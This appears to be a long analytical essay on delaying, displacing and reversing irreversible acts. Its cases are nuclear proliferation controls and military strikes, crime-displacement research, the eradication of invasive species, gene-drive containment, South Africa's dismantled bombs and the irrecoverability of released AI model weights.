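Nuclear suppliers coordinated their export controls in the 1970s partly to stop a buyer refused by one country from buying from another. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argued that such controls can have the useful secondary effect of slowing a nuclear programme even when they do not stop it. A government that cannot buy a part has to smuggle it, accept an inferior one or learn to make its own.

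Delay is valuable because governments change their minds. Suppose a weapons programme would take ten years, and each year the government has a 5% chance of abandoning it. The programme has a 60% chance of producing a bomb. If export controls add five years, though no single control stops the programme, the chance falls to 46%.

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that technology controls are no longer an adequate basis for preventing proliferation. The main reason is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. Kemp argues that nearly every country could make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control.

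Centrifuge plants can be much smaller than the enrichment plants that preceded them. The first American plant to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, at Oak Ridge, employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

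Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concludes in MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had stopped being a real barrier by the end of the 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently. Most of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb, and Kemp thinks the best explanation is their good relations with the United States and other countries. He would therefore rather address the reasons governments want nuclear weapons, such as insecurity and prestige.

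Koch and Kemp can both be right, because a country may be able to build something without being able to build it quickly. Kemp also accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not run a research programme, and that technical barriers can make this weakness worse. Export controls probably work best against governments like these. The delay they cause is hard to measure, because governments that face controls usually also face sanctions and diplomatic pressure.

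Controls also affect how much outsiders know. In 1978 an order for British electrical equipment drew attention to Pakistan's secret centrifuge programme. A country that makes its own parts places no such orders, and Kemp stresses that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect. Tight controls can therefore delay a programme but, if they lead a government to make its own parts, also leave fewer signs of it.

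### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In the 2015 nuclear agreement, known as the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear capability in exchange for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, well below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. It removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and stored them under IAEA seal. The limits increased the time Iran would have needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from a few months to about a year.

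Inspectors also gained a detailed picture of the programme. They monitored workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed a secret supply of centrifuges. The agreement provided both time and knowledge, whereas export controls may provide time but reduce knowledge of the programme.

But both depended on the two sides continuing to cooperate. The agreement took effect in January 2016, and the United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran kept to the main limits for about three and a half years, until mid-2019. It then rebuilt its stockpile, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, a short step from weapons grade.

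In 2021 Iran stopped allowing much of the extra monitoring, and in June 2022 it removed all the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) reported that, as a result, it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could never fully restore that knowledge. Even if Iran readmitted every inspector, they could count only the centrifuges that Iran showed them.

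Critics of the agreement objected that it let Iran keep its enrichment technology and that the limits would expire. The limit on stockpile size, for example, would have lasted until January 2031. These were real weaknesses, although the withdrawal ended the restrictions sooner than the agreement would have. A negotiated limit is still probably a poor way to prevent an act that must never happen, unless the parties use the time it gives them to remove the motives for that act.

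Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, compared policies towards governments that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. Offers of lasting cooperation were the most likely to persuade them to cut back their programmes, while coercion carried the greatest risk of making them speed up. This supports negotiation, although coercion may look worse than it is because governments tend to use it against the programmes that worry them most.

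### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. The raid denied Iraq the reactor completely, since Iraq never replaced or rebuilt it.

Even so, the attack may have brought Iraq closer to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to show that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. USC Dornsife reports that before the attack, Iraq's pursuit of a weapon had been disorganised, and France had promised to shut down the reactor if it detected any attempt to misuse it.

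The political scientist Dan Reiter also argued that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's programme and may have hastened it. Arms Control Wonk (2005) checked Reiter's references and agreed, adding that Iraqi scientists later described a turn to secret uranium enrichment.

Defenders of the raid can fairly reply that it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, which Braut-Hegghammer accepts, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. Petrovics cites Uri Sadot among those who think the case shows that decisive force can reverse a nuclear programme. Israel's 2007 attack on a secret Syrian reactor may be a stronger example, because Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, although Petrovics counts Syria among the countries that responded with more determination.

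A simple calculation shows why the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. Suppose a government needs W more years to build a weapon, an attack destroys D years' worth of progress, and the government then works s times as fast. It will finish after

(W + D) / s

years. The attack therefore gains time only if s is less than 1 + D/W. If an aimless programme needs 20 more years and loses five, the attack backfires if the government's pace rises by more than 25%. If an advanced programme needs one more year and loses five, the pace would have to increase more than sixfold. Osirak resembles the first case, because a directionless programme can easily speed up.

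This favours waiting until a programme is dangerous. But an advanced programme has more trained people and more equipment that an attacker may fail to find, so the same bombs may set it back by fewer years.

The raid also left other countries knowing less about Iraq's nuclear work. Osirak was a known site with foreign engineers and international inspectors. The secret programme that followed grew for most of a decade, and inspectors did not discover its extent until after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

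### The strikes on Iran

Iran's programme was far more advanced than Iraq's when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, mainly because Israel had no bombs that could reach the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, a Washington think tank's analysis of satellite images, reports that 12 of the largest American conventional bombs hit Fordow and two hit the underground plant at Natanz. The strikes also hit more than two dozen buildings at Isfahan, where Iran processed uranium.

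The attacks damaged Iran's ability to make a weapon as well as to enrich uranium. CSIS thinks they probably destroyed the equipment at Isfahan for turning enriched uranium gas into metal. An Israeli ambassador said Israel had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists. CSIS argues that their deaths could matter as much as the loss of the buildings, because running centrifuges requires experience that people cannot get from manuals.

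Early assessments differed on what the strikes had achieved. In a leaked report, analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency concluded with low confidence that the effect was limited. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, thought the damage was significant. CSIS later concluded that the attacks had essentially halted work at the three main sites but had not eliminated the programme. Construction continued at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz that the strikes had not hit.

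Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The strikes wrecked the known plants but may have done less to reduce Iran's ability to build a bomb eventually. The Arms Control Association points out that Iran may have kept centrifuges that inspectors never counted, and still knows how to build more. The deaths of 14 experts could slow that work, but Iran has enriched uranium for two decades and has trained many others.

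Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, by 10 March they had hit Natanz again, apparently to block access to it, and had struck near a defence research organisation that employed people from Iran's former weapons programme. Israel also said it had hit a site near Tehran that could make a component for a bomb. The IAEA had seen no evidence of an organised weapons programme at the time, so it is unclear how much weapons work there was to destroy.

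### Iran's missing uranium

Before the first attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg. No inspector has verified this stockpile since June 2025.

In March 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, estimated that a little over 200 kg of Iran's enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association cites a report that American intelligence agencies believed Iran could reach it through a small opening, but were confident they would notice anyone moving it. Iran may have moved some of the rest before the American strikes, and some may be buried or destroyed at Natanz or Fordow.

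Inspectors did return for a time. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that they had visited many of the sites that the June attacks had not damaged. Their access became much worse after the second war began. In September 2026, four Western powers complained in a statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), that inspectors had been unable to visit any declared nuclear facility since June.

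By 19 November 2026, the situation had barely improved. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025, but Iran had not explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

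A fourth enrichment plant is also unaccounted for. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know exactly where in Isfahan the plant was, what condition it was in or whether it held nuclear material.

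In *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, Stephen N R found no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move towards a weapon. Iran refused to let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ended permanently. An Iranian minister suggested that the requests for access might be meant to find out how well American bombs had worked. The attacks have thus given Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to keep inspectors out.

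### What lost knowledge costs

The strikes on Iran probably bought more time than the raid on Osirak, but nobody can say how much. Iran's known enrichment plants were out of action, and 17 months passed without a confirmed attempt to build a bomb. But in February 2026, PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that the IAEA could not establish whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium. Under the 2015 agreement, inspectors had been able to verify the delay each month.

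An attacker that knows less also has less reason to be reassured when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a government is secretly enriching uranium, and inspectors would discover this nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. Without inspectors, if foreign spies would discover the work only half the time, finding nothing leaves a chance of about 5%. The attacker may then feel compelled to strike again because it cannot rule out secret enrichment, which gives the other government another reason to hide its work.

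Force makes most sense when the act is close to completion, the attacker can find nearly everything that matters, and inspectors or reliable intelligence can follow the programme afterwards. Iran partly met the first condition because it was very close to having weapons-grade uranium, but it had made no known decision to build a bomb. The missing uranium and the fourth enrichment plant suggest that it did not meet the other two conditions.

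## Checking whether blocked actors find another route

After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Criminologists call this "displacement", which means that a blocked actor switches to another place, time, target or method. They have looked for it after many attempts to prevent ordinary crime and have found less of it than most people expect.

### Situational crime prevention

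The British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed situational crime prevention around 1980. It changes the circumstances in which people offend rather than trying to change their characters. In 2003, Clarke and Derek Cornish published a list of 25 techniques in five groups. Some techniques make a crime harder, as a lock does, and others make it riskier or less rewarding. The rest reduce provocations, for example by keeping rival football fans apart, or remove excuses, as a clearly posted rule does.

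Clarke's central claim is that opportunity helps to cause crime. The criminologist Nick Tilley defends it with a thought experiment. If every shop, bank and house lost its locks, guards and alarms, crime would surely rise. These protections must therefore be preventing some crime, not just moving it elsewhere.

Critics answer that a lock does not remove the motive for a crime. A heroin addict who needs money today will try the next house, or rob a pedestrian if all the houses are secure. In this view, prevention only shifts crime to another victim, who may be someone who could not afford a lock, or may suffer a worse crime. If the critics are right, guarding one laboratory will only send a determined person to a less careful one.

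### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures, which contained 574 checks for side effects. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and the opposite, a fall in offending beyond the protected places or targets, in 27%. This fall, called diffusion of benefits, may happen because offenders don't know where the protection ends or decide that the whole area is no longer worth the effort.

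Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented. Where crime moved, the increase nearby was smaller on average than the reduction in the project area, so the projects still reduced crime overall. For example, if burglaries fall by 30 on a protected estate and rise by 10 in the surrounding streets, a third of the benefit is lost.

These percentages are only a rough guide. The reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the original studies were too weak to establish either. Nearly half of the checks looked only at crime in other places. Only 49 looked for a change of method, which may matter most for irreversible acts, and 11 found one. *The Evidence on Displacement*, also from the Center, adds that some displacement is undetectable,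 because an offender who moves to another city or takes up internet fraud no longer appears in the local figures.

A change of method can also take time to appear. When Liverpool put gates across the alleys behind terraced houses, burglars began to break in more often from the front, though not immediately. Burglary still fell substantially overall.

Studies of police patrols at crime "hot spots", the few streets where offences concentrate, are also encouraging. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) pooled 16 studies in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* and found that crime was more likely to fall in nearby areas (diffusion) than to move into them (displacement). Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed many more studies in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*. Of 40 tests that measured crime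 in nearby areas, 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. On average, crime fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the hot spots and by 0.09 in the areas around them. Both effects are small, but critics had predicted that crime would rise in the surrounding areas.

### The Bogotá trial

A much larger experiment in Colombia casts doubt on these results. The typical hot-spot study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, which is too few to detect a slight rise in crime spread over many streets. In 2016 Bogotá's police increased patrols from 92 to 169 minutes a day on 756 streets chosen at random from 1,919 high-crime streets. The city also improved lighting and cleaning on some streets. The trial lasted eight months.

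*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports that crime fell modestly on the treated streets. But nearly 78,000 other streets lay within 250 metres of the streets in the experiment, so even a tiny increase on each could cancel the gain. The paper's best estimate is that the two measures together prevented 177 violent crimes and added 990 property crimes. Neither total differs significantly from zero, but the gap between them does, and the results appear to rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%.

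Blattman and colleagues suggest that two people whom a patrol stops from fighting may never fight, but a thief who meets a patrol steals somewhere else because the motive for theft lasts. They cite similar behaviour by Mexican drug traffickers, who moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and by drunk drivers in India, who took other roads to avoid police checkpoints.

Braga and colleagues criticise the trial because some treated streets were so close to untreated ones that the extra patrols probably affected both, and because it counted robberies as property crimes. Zhong (2024), in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, reanalysed the data with a statistical test designed for such overlaps and got the reverse result. The reanalysis found only marginally significant evidence that violent crime had moved to nearby streets, and no sign that property crime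 had.

Zhong's explanation is that some of Bogotá's violence, such as contract killing, is planned and can take place anywhere. Both analyses therefore assume that planned crimes move and impulsive ones do not, although they disagree about which crimes moved. The idea is plausible, but because it has been used to explain opposite results, neither result supports it much. The trial is stronger evidence that small studies can miss displacement.

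### The gas that lost its poison

Suicide seems a hard test for Clarke's claim, because we might expect someone desperate enough to attempt it to find another method. In 1963, 5,714 people in England and Wales killed themselves, 40% of them with domestic gas, which then contained carbon monoxide. Over the next decade the gas industry switched to gas without carbon monoxide. By 1975 suicides by gas had almost disappeared, and the total number of suicides had fallen to 3,693, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries.

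Clarke and fellow criminologist Pat Mayhew took this as the clearest evidence yet that removing an opportunity can prevent even a deeply motivated act. The figures imply that gas accounted for about 2,290 deaths in 1963 and that deaths by all other methods rose by only about 265 between 1963 and 1975. Even if everyone in that increase would otherwise have used gas, nearly nine in ten of the gas deaths were not replaced by deaths from other methods.

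This calculation assumes that deaths by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. Better emergency treatment, for example, could have saved some people who switched methods and so hidden part of the displacement. Scotland and the Netherlands also removed the poison from their gas, with less apparent effect on suicide. Clarke and Mayhew conclude in *Crime as Opportunity* that suicides by other methods happened to be rising there at the same time, which masked the benefit. They may be right, but displacement would also produce such a rise.

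The British gas case offers some hope of stopping someone in a crisis, like the Germanwings co-pilot. Suicidal crises often pass, so a person who loses the nearest means may no longer want another by the time they could find it. The case is weaker evidence about people who plan for years, because the gas industry made the change largely for economic reasons and had no opponents looking for a way around it.

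### Metal detectors and terrorists

Terrorist groups look for ways around a defence. American airports began to screen all passengers in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased after screening began. Fortifying American embassies led terrorists to seize fewer buildings but assassinate more people, often by attacking embassy staff outside the grounds.

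CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, summarises a review that pooled five studies of airport screening. Screening was associated with about six fewer hijackings and seven more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The overall change was not statistically significant.

The evidence is thin. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, whose 2006 review *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* is the source of these figures, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations. Other attacks may also have increased for reasons unrelated to airports, since several new terrorist groups became active in the 1970s. Many hijackers of that period only wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. Few of them are likely to have turned to assassination, so the detectors probably worked against them.

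Counting attacks can also mislead, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full airliner. Criminologists call a switch to a less harmful act benign displacement, and a switch to a more harmful one malign displacement. If a campaigner who cannot obtain gene-drive mosquitoes organises a protest march, the enforcer has succeeded, because a march does nothing irreversible. If the campaigner instead switched to an organism that spreads faster or is harder to contain, the displacement would be malign.

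A defence against one actor can also open a route for another. After the September 2001 attacks, airlines fitted cockpit doors strong enough to stop hijackers. In 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out of the cockpit.

Enders concludes that governments should concentrate on cutting off terrorists' money, weapons and recruits instead of protecting individual targets. He explains in Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorists "look for the weakest link", whereas losing resources hinders every kind of attack. The same reasoning supports controlling fissile material, which every route to a nuclear weapon requires.

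### When one success is enough

Prevention, like punishment, can work well against ordinary crime and still be too weak against an act that needs to succeed only once. For n independent attempts, each with a probability p of success, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 attempts has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 88%. If better security reduces each attempt's chance to 1%, the overall chance is still about 18%. To reduce the overall chance to 1%, the enforcer would have to cut each attempt's chance to about one in 2,000.

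Even a little displacement can therefore be dangerous. Suppose a new control blocks the method all 20 people planned to use. Sixteen give up, and four find another method, each with the same 10% chance of success. Preventing 80% of the attempts would be an excellent result for a crime prevention project, but the chance of at least one success is still 34%. The four who persist are also likely to be the most determined and perhaps the most skilled, so their chance may well exceed 10%.

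The result is worse if everybody can switch. Suppose the control cuts the first method's chance of success from 10% to 1%, but a second method offers 8%. If all 20 people switch to the second method, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 88% to 81%. An evaluation limited to the first method would show a 90% reduction.

People can also learn from failure. After the IRA tried and failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it warned that "we only have to be lucky once". Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and what people learn from each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 90%. An enforcer can slow this learning by arresting people after a failed attempt and keeping the details of the failure secret.

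But the attempts may not be independent. If all 20 would succeed because of a single flaw in the defences, and that flaw has a 10% chance of existing, the chance of disaster is 10%, not 88%. Finding and fixing the flaw would then be worth more than discouraging a few of the 20 people.

### Predicting displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says three things influence whether blocked offenders switch to an alternative: how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and what other opportunities exist. Before choosing a control for irreversible acts, an enforcer should also ask how long the switch would take, because a delay may leave time to notice it.

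1. How strong is the motive, and how long will it last? When the researchers Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars, 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. An enforcer should expect a higher figure for committed actors.
2. What else would achieve the same aim? The enforcer should start from what the actor wants, not from the method. Someone who wants to end malaria might turn to a different mosquito species or to bed nets. Someone who wants to be the first to release a gene drive would not settle for bed nets.
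3. How long would it take to switch, and would anyone notice? Buying the same organism from another supplier might take a week. Learning to engineer it could take years, and the person would probably need equipment and advice along the way.

The answers help to explain the cases above, and suggest what to expect from someone who has yet to act:

| Case | Motive | Close substitutes | Time to adapt | Displacement |
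|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas suicides | Strong but often brief | Available, but many people did not turn to them | Often longer than the crisis | Apparently small |
| Liverpool burglars | Lasting for some | The front of the house | Short, though the change was not immediate | Partial |
| International terrorists after 1973 | Lasting | Kidnapping, assassination | Probably months | Possibly complete |
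| A biologist who cannot get gene-drive mosquitoes | Probably lasting | Another laboratory's colony, or breeding their own | Weeks to years | Likely if another colony is easy to obtain |

If the answers point to displacement, the enforcer should try to close the likely alternatives at the same time. West Germany made steering locks compulsory on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves switched to older ones. Similarly, if a country required licences for mosquito colonies at universities but not at private companies, people blocked at a university could turn to a company.

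An enforcer can also look for the next route before an opponent does, much as the Livermore weapons laboratory did when it had inexperienced designers work out how to build a bomb. A regulator could give a few biologists a modest budget and a year to work out how they would obtain a banned organism, without building anything. If they find an easy route, the regulator can close it before announcing the ban. Finding none is only moderately reassuring, because a determined opponent may have more time and ideas.

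## Containing or partly reversing an act that has happened

When someone completes the act, its effects may not all be permanent. Containment stops or slows the spread of the harm, and reversal restores some of what existed before. Even if the harm remains, the people harmed can receive compensation, and the community can refuse to let the defector keep the gain.

Iraq faced all four responses after it seized Kuwait in August 1990. American troops moved into Saudi Arabia to keep Iraq from going further. The United Nations declared the annexation void and banned trade in Kuwaiti oil, so Iraq could not profit from it. A coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. Iraq then paid $52.4 billion in compensation, in instalments that ended in 2022. None of this brought back the dead or the oil that burned when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells.

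An enforcer can therefore ask what share of any act's effects people could still stop, slow or offset, who could do it, and how soon.

### Clearing invasive animals from islands

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates, mostly rats, from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. The reported success rate of 88% excludes 167 attempts after which the animals came back. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 78%. The true figure may be lower still, because people tend not to report failures.

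Rabbits are easier than average to eradicate, with 74 successes in 81 attempts. But half of the successful attempts covered 90 hectares or less, and Australia is more than eight million times that size. Spatz and colleagues found that 82% of attempts on inhabited islands succeeded, and note that residents and large size make a project more complex, more expensive and more likely to fail.

What counts as irreversible also depends on technology. Eradicating rats from islands became common only in the 1980s, after poisoning methods improved, and dropping bait from aircraft later made it possible on larger islands. But removing the rats does not undo all the damage they did. Rats reached Lord Howe Island, off Australia, from a grounded ship in 1918 and wiped out five kinds of birds. A team poisoned the rats in 2019, but it could protect only the surviving species.

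Early detection matters because small infestations are much easier to remove. In 2002 the ecologists Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn examined 53 weed infestations in California. Professional teams could usually eradicate those smaller than one hectare, but had eradicated only about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. A weed that doubles its area every year grows from one hectare to more than 100 in seven years.

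The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* shows how much a quick response can matter. When biologists noticed about a square metre of it off Monaco in 1984, nobody removed it, and it spread over thousands of hectares of the Mediterranean. Divers found it in a Californian lagoon in 2000, and a team began treating it 17 days later. The authorities declared it eradicated in 2006, after a campaign that cost about $7 million.

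### Halting a gene drive in the laboratory

Biologists have tried to stop gene drives by releasing a second strain of altered insects that blocks the first. In *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (2024), D'Amato, Taxiarchi and colleagues tested such a strain against a drive designed to wipe out malaria mosquitoes. In a medium-sized cage without the blocking strain, the population collapsed after 274 days. In a similar cage with it, the drive had disappeared by day 180.

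The result was less complete in large cages, where the mosquitoes behaved more as they would in the wild. The drive alone made the population sterile by day 88. The blocking strain prevented this, but 5% to 20% of the mosquitoes still carried the drive during the last 60 days of the experiment.

Both cage populations survived, but most of the remaining mosquitoes carried the blocking gene, so neither population returned to its wild state. Other methods also leave something behind. One disables the drive but leaves it in the insects' genome, according to the review *Gene drives*. Another review, *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives*, explains that how long a blocking gene persists depends on how much it burdens the insects. D'Amato and colleagues deliberately created a strain with a lighter burden. This strain competes better with the drive but is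 probably also harder to get rid of.

In these experiments, the researchers began adding the blocking strain as soon as they had finished releasing the drive, and continued until the experiments ended. After an illegal release in the wild, however, months might pass before anyone noticed, and a few laboratories would have to breed enough insects of the blocking strain for a whole region.

The blocking strain also works against any drive that uses the same gene-cutting enzyme, including one that a community later approves. Releasing it to stop one person's drive could prevent a future campaign against malaria. A regulator should decide beforehand whether it would accept that risk, because there will be little time for debate once someone has released a drive.

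### South Africa's bombs

South Africa had six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990. De Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, and NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* reports that international inspections confirmed the dismantling by that August.

South Africa destroyed its six bombs but kept the highly enriched uranium. NTI puts the amount in each bomb at 50–60 kg, or 300–360 kg for all six. In a reply published by People's Assembly, a website that follows South Africa's parliament, the government confirmed that the country still has highly enriched uranium and has neither diluted it nor sent it to the United States. The IAEA monitors it remotely and by inspection. Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) shows that the stockpile still existed more than 30 years after the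 country destroyed the bombs.

The enrichment of uranium for weapons can be physically reversed by diluting it. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations. South Africa could dilute its much smaller stock but has chosen not to. The knowledge held by the engineers in its weapons programme could not be removed.

Outsiders also cannot be certain that they know about all the uranium. South African History Online says some independent researchers still question whether the government disclosed all it had produced. The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that inspectors found about 400 kg in 1991. If the real total was 14% higher, the missing material would be enough for another bomb of the same type.

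The dismantling still achieved a great deal, because to rebuild its arsenal South Africa would have to remove uranium from a monitored store and restore its weapons workshops, which would give other countries time to respond. But the government reversed its own programme after the Cold War had ended and its reasons for wanting a bomb had weakened, so the case offers little evidence about how to reverse the programme of a government that wants to keep its weapons.

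### Published AI models

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall weights they have released, and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards, for example by training the model further.

Meta tried to contain such a spread in 2023, when the weights of its LLaMA model leaked. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that the company first fought to have the copies taken down, then a few months later released the next version for anyone to download. New Zealand's government had changed course in much the same way after failing to contain the rabbit virus.

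Governments could still make a dangerous model harder to use. The Tech Policy Press opinion article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most users of large models depend on hosting platforms or rented servers, which an American ban could reach. The article concedes that a ban could not easily reach foreign facilities. A ban would therefore be more effective at stopping ordinary companies than a determined group with its own computers.

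Even if nobody can recall a released model, its advantage over other models may fade. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading model with downloadable weights, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, the same unchanged model was 93 days behind.

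The gap is larger for hacking and other cyber skills. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a newer open model six to seven months behind on different tests.

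The commercial value of an AI model falls quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied sales on a large online marketplace for AI models. The typical leading model lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies, even though it still answered questions as well as before.

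A model's capacity for harm need not fade at the same rate as its commercial value. Customers switch to the best model they can afford, but an attacker can keep using an old one that is good enough. A model that is dangerous because it finds software flaws nobody else knows about becomes less dangerous as defenders with better models find and fix those flaws. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that help remains just as useful when better models exist.

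The delay before open models catch up may therefore be more useful than the fading afterwards. It gives governments and companies a few months to see what closed models can do and to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. If the delay shrinks, they lose some of that time.

### Refusing to accept a seizure

When a state has already seized territory, other states can still refuse to recognise the seizure as lawful. In January 1932, after Japan invaded Manchuria, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise territorial changes made in breach of the treaty that outlawed war. Under the principle of non-recognition, now part of international law, states must not recognise conquest as lawful or help the conqueror maintain it. A conqueror therefore cannot rely on other countries to accept its land titles or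 trade agreements for the territory.

Refusing to recognise an annexation seldom removes the occupier, but it can make a later reversal easier. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and allowed their diplomats to keep working in America. When the Soviet Union collapsed 51 years later, the three countries could present themselves as old states regaining their independence.

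Governments do not always withhold recognition for so long. Portugal recognised India's control of Goa 13 years after losing it. In 2019 the United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. A state that expects others to recognise its gains eventually may think territory is worth seizing even if it has to wait.

A victim can also threaten to use force unless the defector gives back what it took. *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* (Onishi 2023), a Japanese study of such threats, identified ten cases between 1946 and 2001. The only success was in 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, but the United States had to promise not to invade Cuba and to remove its own missiles from Turkey. The other nine threats failed and led to fighting, and in six of those cases force restored the earlier situation.

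Military threats of all kinds succeeded about a third of the time in the same period, so these ten threats look unusually weak. But with so few cases, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing one success or none even if the true success rate were one third. The sample also leaves out victims who accepted their loss without making a military threat, so it does not measure how often victims get back what others seize. After the 105 land grabs Altman studied, people could at least return to the land, whereas an extinct species cannot return.

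Denying a defector the gain works best when the gain depends on other people's cooperation. A regulator can deny a company patents and sales for a product it developed illegally, and journals can refuse to publish a scientist's unauthorised experiment. This fails against a country that has captured enough of the Sun's energy to need nobody's cooperation. It also does little against someone who released a gene drive against mosquitoes only to save lives, because the only reward that person wants is for the mosquitoes to disappear.

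### Whether containment deters

If people expect others to undo an act, they have less reason to commit it. Let k be the share of the actor's gain that the response would remove. A self-interested actor goes ahead if

(1 − k)·g > p·f

where g is the gain and p·f the expected penalty, as before. If an act is worth 100 and the response would remove 60% of that, any expected penalty above 40, instead of 100, is enough to deter it.

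Containment might also deter an altruist who would accept prison. Suppose a biologist thinks a gene drive would save 100,000 lives, but expects the authorities to halt an illegal release after it had saved 40,000. If the biologist sees a 50% chance that regulators would approve the drive, asking for permission would save 50,000 lives on average. Asking is then better, as long as the delay causes fewer than 10,000 deaths. The threat of prison would hardly affect this comparison, but if the authorities could not halt the drive, the biologist would expect an illegal release to save more lives.

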